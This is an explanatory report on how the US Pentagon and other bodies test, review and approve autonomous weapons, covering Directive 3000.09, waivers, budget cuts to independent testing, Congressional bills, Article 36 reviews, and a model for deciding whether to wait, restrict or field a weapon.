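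The drawback is that outsiders can't tell how strict the officials have been. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. If past decisions were public, a programme manager could learn from them that, say, 3,000 trials had been enough for one munition and too few for another. Without them, "sufficient" means whatever the three officials accept in private. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) says the Pentagon is serious about having a process but considers the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

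### The waiver for urgent need

In "cases of urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver covers the senior approvals. The duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain because they appear elsewhere in the directive, but no senior official then has to check whether the tests were adequate.

The one-sentence waiver clause doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date or require the missed review to take place later. It specifies who decides but requires no particular evidence, not even that having the weapon is safer than going without it.

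### Changes that trigger a new review

A new version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if it differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, and so falls outside what the officials approved. For the desert munition, the rule might work like this:

| Change | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Engineers correct how it reports its battery level | Tests of the change |
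| Engineers retrain its classifier on new pictures of trucks | Tests, and a new review if the difference is substantial |
| The Army orders a version for snowy towns | A new review, because the environment is different |
| The Army wants it to attack boats too | A new review, because the targets are different |
| The enemy starts using decoys, and nobody alters the munition | More tests if monitoring shows a need, and arguably a new review |

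The last row matters because a weapon can become less effective without being modified, as the Excalibur shell did under Russian jamming. The directive's clause on new reviews refers to variants and modified versions, so it doesn't clearly cover an unmodified weapon when the conditions of the war change. The services must still watch for changes in the environment that call for more tests.

For software, whether a change requires renewed approval depends almost entirely on how officials interpret the word "substantially". If a company updates its munition every month and officials treat each update as substantial, the programme needs 24 reviews a year. If they treat none as substantial, the classifier in use after a year may have little in common with the one they approved, even though each update was small. Even one round of retraining can matter, as it did in Shaya's radar experiment.

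The rules on testing after a change are more exact. Engineers describe a weapon by its operating states, such as searching, tracking and attacking, and by a table that shows which state can follow which. A new state needs tests of its own. A change to the table may require new operational tests of the whole weapon, even if no state is added. Suppose the munition normally waits for confirmation between tracking and attacking. A rule that lets it skip the wait when the radio link fails would add a new path to an attack without adding a state.

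This is the closest the directive comes to matching a particular change with a kind of evidence, but the director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, decides how much of this testing to order.

### What is in force in December 2026

In NSPM-11, its memorandum of 5 June, the White House ordered an update to the 2023 directive, due on 3 September. The 2023 directive was still the latest public version in early December, and nothing public shows what an update would change about testing.

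The Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it. In April, it approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it publicly, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and it suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that the doctrine replaces the senior review.

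NSPM-11 also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Yearly revision would help the rules keep up with the technology, but a weapon that takes five years to develop might have to satisfy five versions of them.

The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some the system wasn't intended for. These definitions are useful because testers can turn them into separate experiments, but they don't include pass marks. The director of national intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, were due to produce standard test methods by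 3 October. The White House can review the methods before publication, and they may be classified.

According to a critique in War on the Rocks, the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. That is slightly too strong, since the memorandum does name the people who must write the test methods. But it leaves open who will run the tests on each system, and the AI test range it proposes depends on funding from Congress.

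### The power to waive tests

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 had already given officials a way around some test requirements. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that the strategy lists testing, evaluation and certification among possible "blockers" and sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, to address them. The board can waive any requirement that isn't in a law passed by Congress. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech about the strategy that the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

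Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board can waive the tests the directive requires. The directive's own waiver for urgent need leaves those tests in place. The strategy's power again concerns who decides. It sets no minimum amount of evidence that must remain after a waiver, and the board exists to make deployment faster.

There is a good case for some of this, because certifying a model protects nobody if the model is out of use by the time the certificate arrives. The War on the Rocks article, though critical of the strategy, calls the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue. It reports that certifying one system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while AI models change every few weeks.

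But the board can remove useful tests as well as pointless ones, and the strategy puts testers under severe time pressure. Under it, a main criterion for future purchases is the ability to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. If such a model ran a weapon, testers would have to run about 100 independent trials a day, without a failure, to reach 2,995 in that time. They could do that in a simulator, but almost certainly not in live trials.

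### The testing office

Independent testing also needs people and money. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the operational testing office. He said the office did redundant and nonessential work and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Former senior defence officials replied that the cuts could speed up fielding but would risk losing independent oversight.

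GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office was cut from 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 to 30 in June, and had 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to 5. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. There are still nearly four programmes per post, up from about three before the cuts, although contractors also do some of the analysis.

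The administration has requested even less for 2027. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document, lists a request of $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation, down two-thirds from $336.1 million in 2026. Over the same period, the regular budget for all research, development and testing would grow from about $145 billion to $219 billion, so the office's share would fall from about 23 cents of every $100 to about 5 cents.

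Congress had not decided by early December. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the overall totals and that the government might shut down on 11 December.

The duty to test still applies if the office is smaller, because the directive covers programmes whether or not the office oversees them. But the service that wants the weapon would test it with less outside scrutiny. This is most likely for cheap drones. The law requires the testing office to oversee major weapons programmes, and GAO asks whether Congress should make oversight explicit for others, including those on a faster purchasing route called the middle tier. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to oversee more of these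 faster programmes.

### The Senate and House bills

In June 2026, two committees of Congress proposed putting some of these rules into law through the annual defence policy bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which would write the senior review into statute. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive the review.

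| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the weapon | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Human supervision, a means to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control |
| Records | Technology that relevant staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind each choice of target |
| Testing | Realistic conditions and adaptive enemies | The same, with specified criteria and a check by the testing office |
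| Failures | Monitoring of each weapon | A shared repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

With the record of target choices, investigators would be able to settle the kind of question that nobody could answer about the Kargu-2 in Libya. They could also check which targets a weapon rejected, as well as which it hit.

The repository could be even more valuable, because near misses happen more often than accidents and so reveal problems sooner. If one unit's drone locks on to an ambulance and the operator stops it, other units with the same software could learn of the flaw before it kills anyone. But the repository will hold only what people report. If one unit records 20 near misses and another records none, the first may have a worse drone, or its commander may report near misses more honestly.

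The requirement for a way to stop the weapon is harder to apply to a drone that can't receive a stop order because it is behind a ridge. Engineers would have to build in a stopping rule beforehand, for example by making the drone abandon its search after 20 minutes without contact. The rule should also work when the software is wrong about whether the drone has contact.

The bill asks for more evidence than any of the administration's 2026 orders, but its central test uses the directive's wording, that weapons function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments". Liang mentions no maximum failure rate. The bill also supports the weapons themselves and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would assign the checking to the office whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds.

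Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved its version in early June. That version is much shorter on this subject. According to Liang, it would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and gives the Pentagon more discretion. The House committee would thus leave the standard of evidence to the department that has to meet it, while the Senate committee would put at least part of that standard into law.

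Neither version had become law by early December. That month the Pentagon was still planning to talk to Congress about legislation for its new Autonomous Warfare Command, and support for the command in the defence bill looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the current Congress ends in January without passing a defence bill, the next Congress will have to start again.

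The Pentagon doesn't intend to wait for Congress to act on its Autonomous Warfare Command. If Congress doesn't act, the Secretary can delegate existing powers to the command, according to an internal memo quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly, and the memo sets no test standard for them.

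### Legal reviews under Article 36

Most countries have no published equivalent of Directive 3000.09, but more than 170 are bound by treaty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires such a review for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

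A reviewer can hardly avoid considering predictability, though Article 36 doesn't mention it. The protocol forbids attacks with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military objective. To decide whether a commander can direct a munition that chooses its own targets, the reviewer needs to know what it is likely to attack where the commander plans to use it.

The answer can differ from place to place, because a much larger share of the same weapon's attacks will be mistaken where targets are rare. A lawyer could reasonably approve it for an area full of enemy vehicles and forbid it in one full of civilian trucks. The words "some or all circumstances" allow for this, and the reviewer can limit where, when and against what the weapon may operate.

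The lawyer can also ask how the weapon behaves when its sensors fail, whether the test conditions resemble the planned use, and what happens after an update. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews advises states to consider a weapon's accuracy and reliability, and to repeat the review after a significant modification. But the guide isn't binding, and the lawyer depends on testers for the accuracy and reliability figures. The lawyer may also have little time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.

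Article 36 requires each state to determine for itself whether using a new weapon would be legal. It doesn't specify how many trials a review needs, and states don't have to publish their reviews or show them to anyone. Two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition from the same test results, and both would have carried out the review that the treaty requires.

### The UN talks in 2026

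A new treaty could set a common standard, but UN talks haven't produced one. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security attributes the failure to reach an agreement partly to disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

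Mother Jones reported that the November 2026 conference in Geneva gave states two more years to make proposals. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. So far the talks have not created a test standard or an international body to apply one, and an official approving a weapon in 2026 has no new international rule to follow.

### Britain's safety cases

Britain, which is bound by Article 36, also publishes rules on the evidence required for its military equipment. In Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence asks suppliers for a safety case, which is a compelling, comprehensible and valid argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Its 2024 policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers testing and assurance over an AI system's whole life and requires more senior approval for riskier projects.

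A British supplier of the desert munition couldn't rely on 2,995 successful searches alone. It would have to explain why those results apply to the road where the army plans to use the weapon, and it would need a new argument for a snowy town. This standard covers the reasoning as well as the tests, and it addresses the weakness that Richard and colleagues found in assurance cases for agentic systems.

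Britain doesn't set a universal failure rate either. Its safety rules generally require people to reduce a risk until reducing it further would take grossly more money or time than it was worth. If another 1,000 simulated searches cost little and might reveal a dangerous fault, the supplier should run them. If the next improvement requires a year of live trials, somebody has to judge whether the added safety is worth the year.

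## Deciding whether to wait, restrict or field

A year of live trials is probably worth the delay if the trials are likely to reveal a dangerous fault and the army can manage without the weapon in the meantime. People who want to wait and people who want to hurry mostly disagree about whether those two conditions hold. One argument for waiting doesn't depend on either condition. The Red Cross holds that commanders may not use a weapon they can't predict, however badly they need it.

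### The case for waiting

A commander who chooses a particular tank to attack can look for civilians near it, but can't do so when launching a munition that finds a tank by itself, because nobody knows yet which tank it will hit or when. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the commander must therefore judge before launch whether every attack the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its search area and at any time while it is active. The judgement must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, such as refugees starting to use a road in the area.

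If the commander can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do where it is used, the ICRC considers launching it "tantamount to blind firing", which the law forbids as an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC thinks complex swarms with emergent behaviour and weapons that go on learning during an attack are likely to be unlawful everywhere. Since 2021, it has asked states for new binding rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limit where and when armies may use the rest, and against which targets.

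Governments that oppose such a treaty can reply that the law requires reasonable foresight rather than certainty. In a paper for the November 2026 conference in Geneva, the United States argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate. It added that weapons with suitable autonomous functions can pose less risk to civilians than weapons without them, according to Actualno's account of a Newsweek report (2026).

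The ICRC doubts that a commander could properly direct a swarm whose behaviour is predictable only as a set of probabilities. The same is true of artillery, but gunners know how their shells scatter, whereas nobody knows the probabilities for a swarm over a town where it has never operated. The legal argument is therefore strong against a weapon that nobody has tested in conditions like those of its planned use. It doesn't establish how long deployment should be delayed, and a commander can sometimes meet the legal concern by using the weapon in a less populated area.

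The law also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, including in their choice of weapon. The ICRC points out that this may oblige a commander to use a weapon that lets a person intervene, or that leaves time to warn civilians. The same rule could favour the autonomous weapon if good evidence showed it would harm fewer civilians than the alternative.

Regan and Davidovic (2023) make a separate, philosophical argument for testing first. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, they extend just war theory, which traditionally covers when a state may go to war and how it may fight, to how a state prepares for war. They argue that a state may build weapons to protect its people but must not prepare in ways that make unjust wars or unjust killing more likely. A weapon that fails in unfamiliar conditions increases both risks, because it can kill the wrong people and an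 adversary may mistake its malfunction for a deliberate attack. So a state must test such a weapon rigorously and review its legality before deploying it.

Rigorous testing has no natural end. Regan and Davidovic accept that the range of situations to test is "immense, if not infinite", and that testers may have to tolerate some risk of failure and concentrate on making failures harmless. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, adds that every repair or new feature can change how a system behaves, and that no military can afford to keep retesting a weapon it constantly upgrades. He concludes that states should ban most such weapons. A general eager to field them could use the same premise to argue against waiting for testing to finish, because it never will.

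This objection is weaker against Regan and Davidovic's position than against Wallach's, because they ask for gradual deployment and a comparison with the alternatives, and don't demand proof of safety. But they don't say what result would be good enough, and neither did Amodei when he refused to supply Claude for such weapons.

A third argument for waiting is that a delay is reversible, unlike a mistaken attack on a bus. If a whole fleet shares a flaw, it may do most of the damage before anyone understands the first mistake. The ICRC similarly argues that weapons are harder to give up once armies rely on them. States banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle, and the ban worked. Armies already relied on anti-personnel mines when states negotiated a ban, and some still refuse to give them up.

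Delay can also do irreversible harm, since soldiers may die during a review whom the weapons could have saved. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports fielding the weapons in small steps rather than waiting. An army can withdraw 20 drones from the front in a day if something goes wrong. Withdrawing 20,000 is much harder, and by then units may have no other way to do the job.

Early failures could also plausibly destroy soldiers' trust, so that they refuse to use even an improved version, though the cases described so far are poor examples of this. If Ukrainian troops gave up on the jammed Excalibur shell, that was a sensible response to a weapon that no longer worked. American Patriot crews, by contrast, trusted their system too much in 2003. Regan and Davidovic want testing to produce calibrated trust, meaning that soldiers rely on a weapon about as much as its performance in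 a given setting justifies. A few early failures in safe conditions may help soldiers develop that trust.

Hiding failures would damage trust more than the failures themselves. War on the Rocks' *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* argues that when tests reveal dangerous behaviour, developers should remove the fault, reduce the risk or, if they can do neither, scrap the weapon. Developers will be less open about faults if every one they admit brings demands to halt all development. That is a good reason not to punish them for reporting a fault, but it leaves open whether the army should field the weapon before they have fixed the fault.

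### The case for speed

Delaying a weapon can also lead to deaths. Mother Jones, citing the UN, reports that drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. If an automatic gun could shoot down some of those drones, people it could have saved would die during each month of its review.

Waiting to field a new gun loses lives only if the gun works and its crews can use it. Fewer lives are lost if the crews already have something that does part of the job. If the new gun would save ten lives a month and the old one saves eight, a month's delay means two more deaths, though a manufacturer can be expected to cite the figure of ten.

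The dominant argument in American policy is that rivals won't wait. In his January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and asks officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. KJZZ reports that Hegseth made almost the same comparison in a speech that month, but spoke of the "impacts" of imperfect alignment instead of the "risks".

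Hegseth gave no figures for either risk, and the sentence covers very different uses of AI. The strategy's seven leading projects range from chatbots for three million staff to experiments with elite combat units. For software that drafts emails, he is probably right, because somebody can correct a bad draft. The failures of a munition that searches for vehicles are much worse, so an official can't assume that Hegseth is right about that too.

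Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by how fast the military adopts technology rather than by reliability or performance. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the strategy also calls for measuring the effect on missions. But the strategy's public text includes no measure of errors, so a project that deploys quickly and fails often could look good in the monthly reports.

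The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 is more cautious, although it says future wars may require fully autonomous systems. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, it tells the military to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and holds commanders responsible whatever automated tools they use. These instructions conflict if the weapon is too fast for anyone to oversee. A commander can then exercise judgement only before launch, which is when the ICRC says the legal judgement must be made.

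The race argument also depends on how much an unreliable weapon helps the side that has it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that poorly validated AI weapons are more likely to underperform in combat, and that policymakers may overestimate them for fear of investing too little. Suppose a drone now succeeds in 50% of its missions, and six more months of work would raise that to 90%. An army that fields the early version and never improves it has more successful missions at first, but an army that waits catches up after 13.5 months (13.5 × 0.5 = 7.5 × 0.9), so fielding first helps only if the war ends before then.

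An army could also field the early version now and upgrade it in six months, which would be better than waiting in either case. Much therefore depends on whether fielding slows the improvement, for instance because engineers spend their time fixing breakdowns at the front, or speeds it up by supplying data.

The kind of unreliability matters too. A drone that misses half its targets gives its owner little advantage, but one that hits nearly every tank and also attacks some farm trucks may give a large advantage to a government that tolerates civilian deaths. The claim that bad weapons don't win wars is therefore less reassuring about drones that attack civilians by mistake than about drones that miss.

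States could agree to slow down together. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pressed in Geneva for quick adoption of binding rules, and that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Washington proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). In its paper, Washington argued that states can update such guidelines faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. A government that cites its rivals' haste to justify its own has a weaker case if it also opposes an agreement that might slow them.

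But such an agreement would be hard to check. Regan and Davidovic note that a weapon's AI is in its software, where other states can't see it, and that any assessment of it soon goes out of date, so governments are likely to assume the worst and hurry. They call this a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes others feel less safe. They think a state has a duty to avoid setting one off, and that it should stop announcing an "AI arms race", publish how it tests its weapons, and consider letting outsiders watch them operate without seeing the code. These steps don't guarantee that a rival will wait, but they would do little harm compared with fielding a bad weapon.

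Supporters of early fielding also argue that some faults appear only in war, and Ukraine's experience with the Excalibur shell gives this claim some support. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* accepts that developers need to test autonomous weapons in real combat, but warns that this could lead governments to look for a conflict to test them in.

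An army can learn much of this without giving the weapon control. It can run the targeting software on drones that people still operate, record what the software would have attacked, and compare that with the operators' choices. This tests the software against real camouflage and jamming, but its mistakes don't kill anyone. Armies that keep no records will learn little even from extensive combat. This method can't show how an enemy would exploit a fully autonomous drone, so some surprises will remain.

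People make mistakes too. During the Iran war, a strike on a school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon opened an investigation. Bloomberg's report gives no cause. Several targeting experts hoped more AI could help prevent errors, for example by automatically checking planned targets against public maps. Such checks would help a human planner, but they don't justify letting a weapon select its own targets.

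An official who claims that a machine is better than people needs error rates for both, measured under similar conditions. The passage that Actualno quotes from the US paper relies on states' experience with autonomy and gives neither rate. In the older Pentagon data on Maven, human analysts recognised objects better than the software did, but the data don't measure how often attacks by either were mistaken.

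Even a fair comparison needs many cases. If investigators found three wrong attacks among 300 by soldiers and none among 300 by the machine, the machine would look better. But if both were equally prone to error, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that soldiers made all three mistakes. The comparison would be even weaker because the soldiers' record would probably come from a war and the machine's from a test range.

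### A simple model of the choice

An official can put these arguments into one comparison. Waiting pays when

p × d × L > T × B

- p is the chance that the weapon has a serious defect.
- d is the chance that testing finds the defect in time to prevent the loss.
- L is the loss if the army fields the weapon with the defect.
- T is the delay in months.
- B is the benefit that the army gives up each month.

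L and B have to be in the same unit, such as lives. The left side is the loss that testing can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the price of the delay. All the numbers that follow are invented. With p = 0.2, d = 0.7, L = 100 and T = 6, the result depends on B:

| | B = 1 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that testing prevents | 14 | 14 |
| Benefit given up | 6 | 18 |
| Better choice | Wait | Field now |

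Two officials could agree completely about the weapon's flaws and still disagree about waiting, because one faces a more urgent threat. The break-even point is a monthly benefit of about 2.3.

Nobody will know the exact chance of a serious defect, p, but an official can work out which values would change the decision. Waiting is the better choice if p is above about 9% when B = 1, or above about 26% when B = 3. Judging whether a new weapon's risk is above or below such a figure is much easier than estimating it precisely.

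The army can also delay for less than six months. Early tests usually find the most obvious defects. Suppose the first two months of testing have a 35% chance of finding the defect, the next two add 20 percentage points and the last two add 15. These periods then prevent expected losses of 7, 4 and 3 respectively. At B = 3, every two months of delay loses 6, so the army should test for two months and stop, even though a six-month delay would be worse than none.

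L depends on the weapon as well as on the defect. Wallach, who also treats risk as probability multiplied by consequences, points out that an autonomous machine gun can do far less damage than an autonomous system that launches ballistic missiles. An official who used the machine gun's numbers for the missile system would badly underestimate the danger.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- It treats a 20% chance of 100 deaths as equal to 20 certain deaths, although a government might reasonably fear the first more.
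- It adds soldiers' and civilians' lives together, although the soldiers may get the benefit while the civilians bear the risk.
- It assumes that a defective weapon does all its damage before anyone withdraws it, and that rivals don't react.
- It has no place for the law. If an attack would be indiscriminate, a large enough B doesn't make it legal.

It also offers only two choices, when an army can field a weapon with restrictions and go on testing it.

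### Fielding with restrictions

Limits on place and time give a weapon fewer chances to make a mistake. A munition that marks 1 harmless vehicle in 1,000 as a target has about an 86% chance of making at least one such error if it searches a wide area and passes 2,000 harmless vehicles. The chance falls to about 2% if it searches a quiet road for 20 minutes and passes only 20. To get the wide search down to 2% by improving the software, developers would need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000, and testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to confirm it.

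Restrictions can therefore replace a great deal of testing, but only if the road is quiet and the munition stays on it. So somebody has to watch the traffic, and testers have to check that the enemy can't mislead the navigation.

The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. This limit also helps because a tank remains a lawful target, while an ordinary truck is one only when soldiers are using it, which a munition can't detect from the truck's shape.

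Armed forces already use restrictions like these. According to the ICRC, they use most autonomous weapons where no civilians are present, or where barriers keep civilians out, and an operator can stop almost all of them. The ICRC worries that armed forces are now loosening these limits. It wants any weapon that an operator can't stop to have an effective way to destroy or disable itself, with a backup.

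Requiring a person to approve each attack restricts the weapon further and makes it semi-autonomous. This works poorly if the person is as rushed and ill-informed as the Patriot crews were, or if the enemy jams the radio link.

Fielding a weapon in small batches at first limits the damage from undiscovered faults. Regan and Davidovic quote a review of testing methods that compares this approach to the training of hospital doctors, who do riskier work unsupervised only as they gain experience. An army might at first certify a munition only for use against tanks in open desert, and keep testing whether it can recognise other vehicles.

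A few early searches without a fault are weak evidence that the weapon is reliable, though. If a fault occurs once in 100 searches on average, a first batch of 20 has only an 18% chance of revealing it. The army should decide beforehand what results would justify expanding the weapon's use. For example, it could require 299 recorded searches without an unintended engagement before enlarging the search area. Otherwise it may expand use simply because nothing has gone wrong yet.

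The invented numbers from the model show when this middle course is worthwhile. Suppose the restrictions last six months, preserve half the monthly benefit, and hold the loss from a defect to 10 during that period. Testing continues and still has a 70% chance of finding the defect before unrestricted use begins. The table adds the expected loss from defects to the benefit given up, so lower is better:

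| Choice | Total cost at B = 1 | Total cost at B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Field now without restrictions | 20 | 20 |
| Wait six months | 12 | 24 |
| Restrict for six months | 11 | 17 |

Restriction is the best option in both columns, but only by a small margin at B = 1. It is no longer the best in either column if the restrictions preserve less than a third of the benefit, as might happen when a drone needs approval by radio and the radio is jammed.

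### The counter-drone memo of autumn 2026

The Pentagon has already adopted something like this comparison for counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 requires officials to treat delays in approving such weapons as operational risks. ExecutiveGov reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, which are the two sides of the inequality. The published accounts give no method for estimating either.

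The memo also directs officials to give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, while the longer paperwork continues. A time limit is a useful safeguard, and the Pentagon's urgent-need waiver for autonomous weapons lacks one. But the limit helps only if the approval ends on the set date. If officials renew it without looking at new test results or records of use, a temporary approval becomes a permanent one based on less evidence.

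To save time, the services must reuse one another's test results, according to a Pentagon statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. They also may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. These rules make sense when the conditions match, but a gun that is safe at a desert base may not be safe at one next to a town, where missed shots can land on houses. Officials therefore have to define the "same use" carefully.

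The memo puts more pressure on officials who refuse a request than on those who approve it, so an official who doubts a system can avoid trouble by approving it. A refusal needs a signed explanation, which goes to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an official doesn't act within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected version of 5 November describes delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". None of the published accounts mentions a similar record of the risk of approving a system.

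Requiring written reasons for approvals too would fix this with little extra work. Whatever the decision, an official would then have to state the expected benefit, the worst likely failure and the test results behind both figures.

The memo's presumption in favour of approval may suit counter-drone systems better than other weapons. Drones are objects, and bases face frequent incursions, so delay leaves them exposed. The memo covers jammers and sensors as well as guns, and many of these systems are not autonomous weapons. The Pentagon says the memo doesn't change the rules for using them or authorise anyone to compromise public safety. It would be a mistake to apply the same presumption to a munition that searches for vehicles.

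### Three weapons, three decisions

The case for fielding the ship's gun that shoots down missiles is strong. Without it a missile could sink the ship, and the gun's targets are fast and distinctive. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, said the risks of such systems on the high seas remain relatively limited, according to Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. The navy should field the gun under supervision and use exercises to check whether it confuses missiles with friendly aircraft. The navy would need much more evidence before fielding the same gun near an airport, or on land beneath busy flight paths.

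The munition that searches for and attacks vehicles is a good candidate for restrictions. An army could reasonably field a small batch over a stretch of desert road closed to civilian traffic, if each one searches for no more than 20 minutes and attacks only tanks, and if tests support that use. The ICRC would consider the launch itself indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could foreseeably trigger an attack. The army should wait before using the munition against pickup trucks that soldiers have taken over, because fleeing families drive the same kinds of truck.

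Even with tanks, accurate recognition doesn't remove every danger, because a munition may correctly identify a tank parked beside a clinic and kill the patients. Gisel gives a similar example, in which a munition finds an enemy radar on a structure that civilians also use. Keeping the munition away from towns will help with this problem, which better pictures of tanks or radars won't solve.

A drone that chooses people to attack in a town is the hardest case. If it looked for ten fighters among 5,000 residents, found all ten, and wrongly marked 1 in 1,000 of the others as fighters, about a third of the people it marked would not be fighters. Some of the ten might also no longer be lawful targets, because a fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is protected from attack. The ICRC notes that a person's status can change within seconds. In sensor data, someone putting down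 a rifle to surrender may look much like someone about to raise it.

More months of testing may not solve this, because testers need to know the right answer for each case. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium interpret it as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a request to talk. Testers could teach a drone to hold fire whenever it sees a white flag, but they couldn't list every gesture a frightened or injured person might make.

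Human control doesn't guarantee restraint. Ukrainian civilians say drones hunt them while they shop or go to school, and WGCU reports that people still control those drones remotely. But removing the operator wouldn't stop a commander who wants to kill civilians, and it would let that commander do it with fewer people.

On present evidence, an army shouldn't field this drone to choose human targets on its own, and shouldn't set a date for doing so. It can still fly the drone over the town with a person selecting each target, and that person should hold fire when the picture doesn't show whether someone is still fighting.
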